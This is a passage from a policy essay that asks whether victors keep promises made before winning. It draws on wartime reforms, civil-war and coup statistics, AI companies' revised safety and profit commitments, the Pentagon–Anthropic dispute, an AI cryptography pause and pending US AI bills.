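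The delay also affected the form independence took. Britain partitioned the country into India and Pakistan, and in the violence that followed at least several hundred thousand people died and about 15 million fled their homes. Nobody knows whether an earlier transfer of power would have prevented this, but a compromise between Congress and the League was harder to reach in 1946 than it would have been earlier, when the League was weak.

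### Spain: whether the revolution could wait

When Spanish generals rebelled against the Republic in July 1936, armed workers helped defeat them in Barcelona and Madrid, and unions and peasants took over factories and land in much of the Republic's territory. The Republic's supporters then argued about what to do with this revolution. Communists, moderate socialists and liberals wanted to win the war first, while the anarchists and the POUM, a small anti-Stalinist Marxist party, thought the war and the revolution were inseparable.

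The case for waiting was mainly military. General Franco had professional troops and help from Germany and Italy, and militias that debated their orders were unlikely to stop him. The Republic needed a single army and factories that made what the army required. It also needed the support of small farmers and shopkeepers, who might prefer Franco if they expected to lose their property. Britain and France were refusing to sell the Republic weapons and were unlikely to change their minds if it became a revolutionary state.

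Those who refused to wait replied that workers had risked their lives for the revolution and would not fight as hard to restore their old employers. They also foresaw that if the militias gave up their weapons, whoever commanded the new army and police would decide what happened after victory. They added that moderation might not win over Britain and France anyway, and it never did.

The Soviet Union supplied most of the Republic's foreign arms, which gave the Communists influence far beyond their original numbers. In May 1937 police tried to take Barcelona's telephone exchange from the anarchists, and hundreds of people died in several days of street fighting. The government then banned the POUM, whose leader, Andreu Nin, died at the hands of Soviet agents. In August it sent troops into Aragon, where they broke up many of the collective farms. Franco won the war in 1939, so the revolution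 promised for after a Republican victory never took place.

The anarchists were right that waiting would not keep the question open, because their own side began to reverse the revolution almost two years before the war ended. Their opponents may still have been right about how to fight. George Orwell, who served in the POUM's militia and defended its members afterwards, later concluded that more revolution would probably not have saved the Republic, because Franco had better weapons. Supporters of an AI race make a similar point when they say that plans for using victory are useless to the side that loses. As in Spain, this can be true even when the people urging everyone to wait do not intend to leave the decision open.

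### Two reforms settled before victory

Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared slaves in rebel territory free, but it rested on his wartime powers as commander-in-chief. In a speech in February 1865, Lincoln said people might object that a court could find it invalid, that it might free only those who reached Union lines, and that it might not cover children born later. He called the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery throughout the country, "a King's cure for all the evils".

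The Senate approved the amendment to abolish slavery in April 1864, but in June it fell short of the necessary two thirds in the House of Representatives. In November Lincoln won re-election, and his party won enough seats to pass it in the next Congress. He asked the old House to vote again, arguing that if the amendment was going to pass, sooner was better. On the day of the vote, 31 January 1865, he nearly lost his majority because of rumours of Confederate peace envoys. Some members would not support abolition if it might prevent a settlement. Lincoln wrote a note saying that no envoys were in the city or likely to be in it. This was true, but he knew they were on their way to meet Union representatives in Virginia. The amendment passed by 119 votes to 56, two more than it needed.

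The early vote on the Thirteenth Amendment may have saved only some months, since the next Congress would probably have passed it too. But during those months the war ended and Lincoln was assassinated. Congress had set the terms before victory, and the victors then had the power to insist on them. The states completed ratification in December. Eight of the 27 that had ratified by then were former Confederate states, which Washington had pressed to ratify before they could rejoin the Union.

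In Britain, men generally had to occupy the same home for a year to qualify for a vote, so many soldiers and munitions workers had lost theirs. No party wanted to hold an election without them, so in October 1916 the Speaker of the House of Commons began chairing a private conference of members from all the main parties. Within four months they agreed on votes for nearly all men, and a majority also recommended votes for some women. The Representation of the People Act became law in February 1918, the month before a German offensive that came close to breaking the British line. It increased the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

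Women got less than they had asked for. Those under 30 still could not vote, which excluded many of the munitions workers whose war service had strengthened the case for reform. Members of Parliament set this limit because they did not want women to outnumber men among voters. Most campaigners accepted the compromise, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. By then millions of women could already vote, and no party could ignore them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise suggests that a partial early agreement can make the rest easier to obtain if it gives the claimants power of their own.

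Besides timing, Britain and Prussia differed in what politicians expected from reform. British politicians were arguing about how far to extend a system that most of them expected to do well under, while the Prussian conservatives expected reform to destroy them. The British Act also more than doubled Ireland's electorate just before the election that ended Redmond's party.

### Who gains by waiting

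A government fighting a long war offers reforms because it needs soldiers, workers and public order, and it needs these less once it demobilises. India's experience in 1919 fits this pattern, as does the nervousness in the US House when peace seemed near. A government in an AI race would need engineers, chips and electricity, but not millions of volunteers. The public would therefore have less bargaining power even before the race was won, and the engineers would lose some of theirs once AI systems could do their work.

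Waiting also weakened the people who had agreed to it. Redmond relied on a suspended law when he urged Irishmen to enlist, and his voters deserted him when it stayed suspended. The German Social Democrats split in April 1917 over their support for the war. In both countries, more radical rivals who were not interested in the original offer gained support. A winner that sincerely intends to negotiate later may find that the moderates it was dealing with have lost their authority.

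In most of these cases, however, the government that made the promise did not have overwhelming power over the claimants after the war. Irish rebels could make their country ungovernable, German sailors and workers could bring down a monarchy, and Britain could not afford to hold India. Delay often changed what the claimants wanted, but they still had some power to press their demands.

The freed slaves of the American South were in a weaker position, because the Union had won completely and they depended on its continued goodwill. Abolition was already in the Constitution, but the question of their political rights had waited until after the war. From 1867 Congress gave black men in the South the vote, partly because the Republican Party needed their support there, and the army protected them. Northern voters gradually lost interest, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using troops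 to defend the last Republican governments in the South. By the early twentieth century, the southern states had taken the vote away from most black men. The constitutional ban on slavery survived, although those states used its exception for convicted criminals to force many black prisoners to work.

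## Statistical studies of victors and their promises

To estimate how often winners keep their word, researchers would need a list of every case that fits a definition, including the unremarkable ones. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for promises about how victory would be used. Political scientists have instead counted wars between former partners, civil wars that broke out again, and elections after coups.

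### Partners who win together

Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies will win the AI race, but its members would then have to get along with each other. In *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017), the political scientist Scott Wolford studied how long peace lasts among states that have won a war together. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) suggests that this peace often breaks down. Of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, Phillips and Wolford count 12 in which at least two members later fought each other.

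Wars between members of a winning coalition were more likely when power shifted within the coalition, as the bargaining models predict, but only when the defeated side was not powerful enough to keep the winners together. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would face no enemy that powerful, and power would also shift within it if one member's AI kept improving faster than its partners'.

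The 12-in-26 figure is a loose measure, because two members of a large coalition are likely to fight eventually, perhaps over something unrelated. The Allies of 1945 presumably count as a failure because China and the United States fought in Korea from 1950, but China had a new government by then.

The count also does not separate coalitions that agreed beforehand how to divide the spoils from those that waited. Austria and Prussia took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 without agreeing what to do with them, then quarrelled over them and went to war with each other two years later. Serbia and Bulgaria had agreed how to divide most of Macedonia before they attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1912, but they still fought each other over it the following summer.

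### Does victory bring a longer peace?

Civil wars are more numerous, and scholars disagree about the best way to end them. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter found that negotiation ended 55 percent of the wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 percent of civil wars. Talks to end civil wars always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Her later article *Designing Transitions from Civil War* reports that more than half of the combatants who entered negotiations went back to war, even though they risked elimination on the battlefield.

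Walter's explanation is a commitment problem like the one in the bargaining models. The outside power solves it by providing enforcement, which is the subject of the third test. *Civil War Termination*, a review of this research, reports that Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis similarly found that peace breaks down sooner without a complex international peacekeeping operation. But few civil wars reached a settlement, so "always" is based on a small number of cases. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee deals that look likely to hold anyway.

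If enemies break their promises so easily, it might be better to win outright. Harrison Wagner argued that a settlement leaves both sides able to restart the war, while victory destroys the loser's organisation. Roy Licklider tested this on 91 civil wars in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995). Victory brought a more stable peace than settlement did, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups.

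Monica Duffy Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) draws on 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. For those that had ended by the early 2000s, Toft recorded whether war broke out again and how the country's score changed on a standard democracy scale from −10 to 10.

| How the war ended | Wars that broke out again | Democracy score 20 years later, compared with the start of the war |
|---|---|---|
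| Rebel victory | 2 of 33 (6%) | More than 2 points higher |
| Government victory | 8 of 48 (17%) | 1 to 2 points lower |
| Negotiated settlement | 5 of 23 (22%) | About 6 points lower |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 4 of 13 (31%) | No clear change |

Overall, 12 percent of victories and 22 percent of settlements led to another war. After Toft allowed for the death toll, the intensity of the fighting and what the war was about, victory lowered the chance of renewed war by 24 percentage points compared with other endings, while a settlement raised it by 27 points. Settlements made countries nearly five points more democratic after five years, probably because many of the deals required elections, but the gain did not last.

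These are the best statistics in favour of winning first. They suggest that a compromise among armed rivals can lead to less peace and less political freedom than a clear victory. Toft thinks settlements have failed because they reward the parties for cooperating but do little to punish those who break the deal. She concludes that a better settlement would do both, not that outsiders should let civil wars run until someone wins.

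The finding rests on few cases. If two of the five failed settlements had held, the failure rate for settlements would have been 13 percent, about the same as for victories. Even if the type of ending made no difference, there would be about a one in five chance of at least five of the 15 relapses falling among the settlements. Toft's full model makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results for settlements and rebel victories lose statistical significance when the model also includes income per head. Toft attributes this to missing income figures for more than half of the wars.

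The relapse rate also depends heavily on what counts as a new war. Ömür Yılmaz, in *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence*, reports that 77 of the 144 civil wars that had ended since 1945 had relapsed by the end of 2004. That is 53 percent, compared with 16 percent across all the endings in Toft's table. Toft counted only wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and generally treated a war as over only after five years without violence. A deal that collapsed within months might therefore not appear as a failed settlement.

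### Which wars end in a settlement?

Patients in intensive care die more often than patients on an ordinary ward largely because they were sicker before treatment. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Armies may similarly turn to negotiation in wars that neither side can win, where peace would be hard to keep however the fighting stopped.

Toft's figures fit this explanation. Conflicts that ended in settlements lasted 173 months on average, and those that ended in victory lasted 66. These averages include the fighting after a relapse, which exaggerates the difference. But the five relapses after settlements would each have had to add about 40 years of war to account for the whole difference.

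Toft did add the length of the war to her model, and the result did not change. That helps only if length captures what made those wars difficult. Length does not measure, for example, how much the two sides distrusted each other or whether each controlled territory it could defend. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would pick at random the wars that had to end in a deal.

The same problem would affect any comparison of AI agreements with unrestricted races. Governments would probably seek an agreement when they feared each other most, so agreements could have a poor record even if they reduced the danger. Agreements could also have a good record without reducing the danger, because governments that already trust each other find it easier to sign.

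### What a lasting peace leaves out

Wagner argues that peace lasts after victory because the loser can no longer fight. In terms of the three tests, the loser has lost its means of enforcement. The peace may last because the winner has been generous, or because the loser cannot resist even if the winner treats it badly. Both cases count as successes when the measure is whether war resumes.

Licklider found that in identity wars, victory was less likely than a settlement to break down but more likely to lead to genocide. Walter notes that most civil wars ended with the extermination, expulsion or capitulation of the losers. An expelled group will seldom restart the war, so some of the worst outcomes look like the most durable peace.

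The democracy scores are a better guide to how winners rule, and they support Toft's case for rebel victory. But the rebels had mostly overthrown very authoritarian governments, which left more room for improvement, and on average their countries remained authoritarian twenty years later. A country's score is also weak evidence of how the winners treated the people they had beaten.

Toft's main example of a rebel victory is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Movement took power in 1986. The new government offered senior posts to former rivals, absorbed soldiers from the armies it had fought, and set up elected councils down to the village level. Income per head, which had fallen to 58 percent of its level at independence, recovered to 80 percent by 1997. This was a great improvement for people who had lived under Idi Amin and Milton Obote.

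Museveni was slower to give up power. His movement promised to govern for an interim four years, then extended that by five. He did not allow other parties to compete until 2005. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, cite him as a president who changed the constitution to stay in office, by removing the limits on terms and age. Museveni is therefore an example of a winner who used victory well in many ways but did not let others decide when his rule should end.

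### Soldiers who promise to leave

Coups test whether winners give up power more directly than civil wars do, because a small group suddenly takes control of a state and often promises to hand power back. In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2019) studied military regimes that came to power in coups between 1946 and 2014. They found that leaders who had overthrown an elected government were less likely to hold elections than other coup leaders, except when they had ties to American military aid. Holding an election is an uncertain sign of good faith, because a coup leader can use one to justify staying in power.

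*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) measured how often elections took place and what happened to the coup leader. It counted an election as competitive if opposition was allowed, more than one party could run, and the leader's office was at stake.

| Successful coups | Competitive election within five years | Coup leader out of power after the election |
|---|---|---|
| 167 in 1960–1990 | 25% | 78% |
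| 43 in 1991–2004 | 74% | 76% |

The last column covers all competitive elections after coups with available information, including some held more than five years later. If the elections held within five years were typical, about 20 percent of coups in the earlier period and 56 percent in the later one led to a competitive election that left the coup leader out of power. The data do not record what each leader had promised, so these rates of handing over power do not show how often leaders kept their word.

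Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a model. A coup leader who tries to stay in power without an election succeeds with probability β. Success is worth 1 to him and failure is worth 0. An election is worth t, because it may produce policies he likes even if he leaves office. He therefore calls an election only if t is greater than β. If t is 0.6, a leader with an even chance of staying in power without an election will call one, and a leader with a 90 percent chance will not.

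During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated friendly dictators. Afterwards they began to make aid conditional on elections, so leaders who needed the money had more to lose by not holding them. In Niger, aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget, and the officer who took power in 1999 quickly assured the European Union that elections would follow. Across the whole sample, dependence on Western aid made elections more likely after the Cold War but not during it. If this is right, the soldiers' attitudes mattered less than whether someone could penalize them for staying in power.

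Another selection effect is that the expectation of having to hold an election makes a coup less attractive to anyone who wants to rule for life. Successful coups fell from about 5.4 a year in the first period to 3.1 in the second, and the people who still attempted them may have been more willing to leave office. The rise from 25 to 74 percent may therefore overstate how much pressure changed individual leaders' behaviour. But deterring would-be dictators is itself a benefit, and limits on the use of AI, agreed in advance, might likewise make the race less attractive to those who most want to dominate others.

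Not everyone agrees that outside pressure was decisive. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, by the political scientist Sebastian Elischer, reports on his work with Justin Hoyle on 32 post-coup situations between 1989 and 2017. The juntas gave up executive power in half of them. In the 12 transitions that Elischer and Hoyle studied closely, dependence on aid made no discernible difference. Juntas tended to stay if the whole army supported them, and to leave if it was divided or if civil groups could bring large crowds onto the streets. The two studies differ on who applied the pressure, but in both, juntas were more likely to leave when someone could make staying difficult.

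The record has worsened since. Jonathan Powell (not the Robert Powell of the bargaining models) and Salah Ben Hammou reviewed African coups in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’* (2022). Of 11 coups between 2003 and 2012, only two ended with a coup-maker keeping power through an election. Soldiers who stayed out of the election did not always accept its result for long. The armed forces later intervened against the winners of elections that followed coups in Mauritania in 2005, Egypt in 2011, Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2014.

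By contrast, Yekple and Mitkov found that none of the 11 African coups between 2020 and 2025 had led back to civilian rule by March 2026. Some of these juntas had been in power for only a few months and may still hand it over. But the leaders in Chad and Gabon had already used elections to entrench themselves. In Gabon, the junta promised to transfer power to civilians, then its leader resigned from the army, ran for president and won more than 90 percent of the vote. Egypt's army also promised to restore democracy, and announced a timetable within days of its 2013 coup. According to Good Authority, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi won 97 percent of the vote less than a year later, in a race that no major opposition party contested.

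In the surveys Yekple and Mitkov analyse, 54 percent of Africans would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who supported intervention were willing to let soldiers take power first, on the understanding that they would then hand over to an elected government.

### Winners who could still fall

The victors in these samples still had much to fear, because a coup leader who breaks a promise to leave can lose power in other ways. Goemans and Marinov recount that the Greek colonels who seized power in 1967 held it until a botched foreign intervention brought Greece close to war with Turkey. The Conversation lists two coups in Burkina Faso in 2022, and the second overthrew the leader of the first.

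Toft's sample leaves out the most unequal conflicts by design. A conflict counted as a civil war only if the stronger side suffered at least 5 percent of the deaths, a rule meant to exclude massacres and genocides. The rule is sensible in a study of civil wars, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might defeat its rivals almost without loss, and the rule removes the cases most like that.

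A supporter of deferral could argue that a winner with no possible challenger would behave better than the winners in these studies. Toft suggests that governments become more repressive after a settlement because they are trying to prevent another war, and that victorious governments remain wary of opening up politics. A winner that no one could challenge would have less to fear, and so less reason to repress anyone. This is plausible, and no sample can rule it out.

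But the winner would also have less reason to let anyone else decide. In Goemans and Marinov's model, a leader who is certain to keep power can never gain more from holding an election than from staying in office.

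## Advance commitments by AI developers and governments

The leading competitors in the AI race have already made promises about what they would do as they came closer to winning. They made many of these promises when their systems were weak and their companies were worth far less than they are now. What has since happened to these promises is the most direct evidence of how such commitments fare in this race. These companies still depend on investors, regulators and customers, whereas a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might not.

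### Sharing the gains

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap was meant to keep the company from having an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

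OpenAI removed the cap on investor returns in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the change simplified the company's structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued in May that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Investors also wanted the change, and SoftBank could have cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

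Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion of profits. If profits came to exactly that, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, and it gets $260 billion under the new ones. If they came to $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion. With these invented figures, the new terms are better for the nonprofit up to about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. (The nonprofit will also get extra shares if OpenAI's value reaches a certain milestone, which the example leaves out.)

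So the nonprofit gave up the most if one company captures a large part of the world economy, which is the case the cap was meant for. Altman's reason for removing the cap was that this case had become unlikely. If investors had believed that, a cap of 100 times their investment would have cost them little, though OpenAI had expected to set lower caps for later investors.

OpenAI had also agreed in advance that Microsoft, its largest investor, could use OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, and that OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces this clause through the companies' official texts. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had arrived were unchanged. On 27 April they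 dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, whether or not AGI arrives. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that both companies gave clarity, flexibility and predictability as their reasons.

Those are respectable reasons, because a date is much easier to check than the arrival of AGI. Microsoft also agreed to the change, so nobody broke a contract. But the clause was also supposed to protect the public by keeping AGI out of a commercial partner's hands, and the public had no say when the two companies removed it.

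### Holding back

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, which left it to judge whether any rival qualified.

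Euronews (2026) reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not include the pledge. That month Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is a serious argument against the old pledge, since helping the leader would also have helped it to dominate. But a general aim of sharing sets no condition that would oblige OpenAI to act at a particular moment. Keeping the pledge would also have required a much larger sacrifice by 2026, when OpenAI had two American rivals at about its own level and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

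Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, shortly before it first had to meet its third security level, it narrowed that level to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

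Anthropic explained that stopping while less careful companies continued could make the world less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities had proved harder to interpret than it expected, and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that rivals might be less careful, but it learned about the difficulty with the tests afterward. That difficulty supports Amodei's complaint that lines drawn early can look silly later.

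Google also changed its commitments, for more purely competitive reasons. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The ban on building weapons was as easy to understand in 2025 as in 2018, so Google was not correcting an obscure technical rule. Its leaders may still have changed their minds sincerely, as many people did about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine.

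### Promises that held

OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control survived because officials outside the company had the power to insist on it. OpenAI planned in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to stop it. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' income when deciding on safety and security. However, AP (2025) describes the business as "technically" under nonprofit control, and nobody yet knows how the nonprofit would act in a crisis.

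Safety policies have also led developers to restrict their own products. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The original 2023 version of OpenAI's policy required the company to stop developing any model that safeguards did not bring below the critical level. A 2025 revision allowed development to continue under strong enough protections.

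### Interest or correction?

The decision models favour early terms that the parties can correct later, so revising them is not in itself a failure, but it matters who can revise them.

| Original term | What replaced it | Outsiders whose consent the company needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | A stake of about 26 percent for the nonprofit | Investors and two state attorneys general |
| OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival | A general aim of sharing AI widely | None |
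| OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft | Fixed dates in 2030 and 2032 | Microsoft |
| Google's ban on weapons work | General principles | None |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Published plans and reports, and a conditional promise to delay | None |

If companies were only correcting terms they had written in ignorance, some changes should have made the terms stricter to the company's disadvantage. Some did, but mostly in the terms for releasing a model. Changes to the terms on whether to build a model, how much to earn from it, or when to stand aside for a rival gave developers more freedom. This pattern suggests that competition explains most of the loosening. It does not prove bad faith, because a company can be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

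Small changes are harder to judge. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Removing one word doesn't commit a company to anything, but a series of such edits can change what the company thinks it has promised.

Better evidence would come from how a company acts once its stated reason for a change no longer applies. If Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because rivals would not join in, it should restore the commitment once a law or treaty binds them all. If Google wanted to help democracies lead, it should turn down military work unrelated to that goal. Companies could also write down in advance what would justify a revision and let someone with no financial stake decide whether those conditions had been met. Refusing to do so would make the self-interested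 reading more likely.

### The dispute over military uses

In early 2026 Anthropic kept a commitment despite much more serious consequences. Its contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept this term.

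In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the department use Anthropic's AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but he thought current AI too unreliable for them. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a full picture of anyone's life.

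According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier jeopardise military operations. The Department's position has a strong democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

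If the Department really planned neither use, the two sides were arguing over who would have the right to decide if someone proposed such a use later, which Grossman and Hart call a residual right. Few rules settled that. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. No law dealt specifically with using AI to combine records that the government had bought legally.

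The Department had most of the leverage. It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic had some leverage because the military used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, so removing it would be inconvenient. But within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Department's classified networks, which Altman said contained similar limits. In March, Hegseth applied the label, and the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

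In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority said the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to reconsider (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

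Anthropic kept its word, but this limited only what the Department could do with Claude, and the Department could buy AI from other companies. The courts could rule only on how the government had treated a company that objected, not on whether the government should be free to conduct AI surveillance with data it has bought.

### The pause in code-breaking research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its AI's code-breaking results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. But unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported these to the US government.

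*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken this encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and the administration asked the companies to pause. One fear was that China would steal the work. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google had stopped in November and OpenAI had also paused.

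The public learned of all this only in December. On the 2nd, the NSA disclosed the discoveries and urged everyone to upgrade their encryption (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By 8 December, the NSA was disputing the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

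Nobody had decided in advance who should control such research. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for AI researchers who work on sensitive cryptography, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The government needed the companies' cooperation because they had the findings and the experts. It seems to have got that cooperation more easily than in the dispute over Claude, perhaps because neither side wanted knowledge of the weaknesses to spread. Altman said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

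The pause also had drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said the delay at Anthropic lasted nearly two months, and some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Amodei wants democracies to use their lead to proceed cautiously, and this pause may have used up much of that lead in a single field. Some foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own work if the government classifies it, much as Britain lost access in 1946 to atomic research that its scientists had helped to create.

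In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began a public competition to find encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and in 2024 it published the first standards. Although NIST was preparing for quantum computers rather than AI, a replacement was ready when AI exposed weaknesses in the old methods. Those weaknesses do not affect the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

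### What US law would settle in advance

A president can withdraw a commitment as quickly as a company can. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A law is harder to undo than an executive order. Since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but they must publish their reasons within 30 days.

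Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing their leaders for a vote on another bill.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The original would have required audits, incident reports and risk management plans under uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act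 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

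These bills would settle who may stop a company from releasing a dangerous system before anyone wins the race. This improves on voluntary policies, which a company can change when they become expensive. But as Transformer and the sponsors describe them, the bills cover only companies' conduct. They would not settle how the government may use a decisive capability, what it would owe other countries, or whether the Pentagon may use AI for the purposes Anthropic refused. Even the SAFE AI Act's limits might come late, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

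## Designs for agreements made before the outcome is known

The bills before Congress would limit companies, but none of them would bind a government that had won the race. Researchers have designed agreements that might bind one, though most have not been put into practice. The main difficulty is enforcing them, as it is with promises to be fair after victory.

### A short reflection

One proposal, the "short reflection", is for rival states to agree, before any of them deploys a powerful AI, on what it may do. The name plays on the "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its largest questions at leisure. In the proposal's scenario, one state is about two years from deployment and its rivals know this. The rivals could accept the outcome, try to stop it with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, or negotiate. The two main clauses of a negotiated agreement would bar anyone from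 deploying a system before showing that it reliably does what its operators intend, and would permit only certain uses.

Negotiators would easily agree to permit medical research and clean energy and to rule out promoting one state's ideology. They would spend most of their time on the uses in between. Physics research, for example, might produce a new source of energy or a new weapon. Even preventing global catastrophes could be contentious, because it might require watching other countries or interfering with their armed forces.

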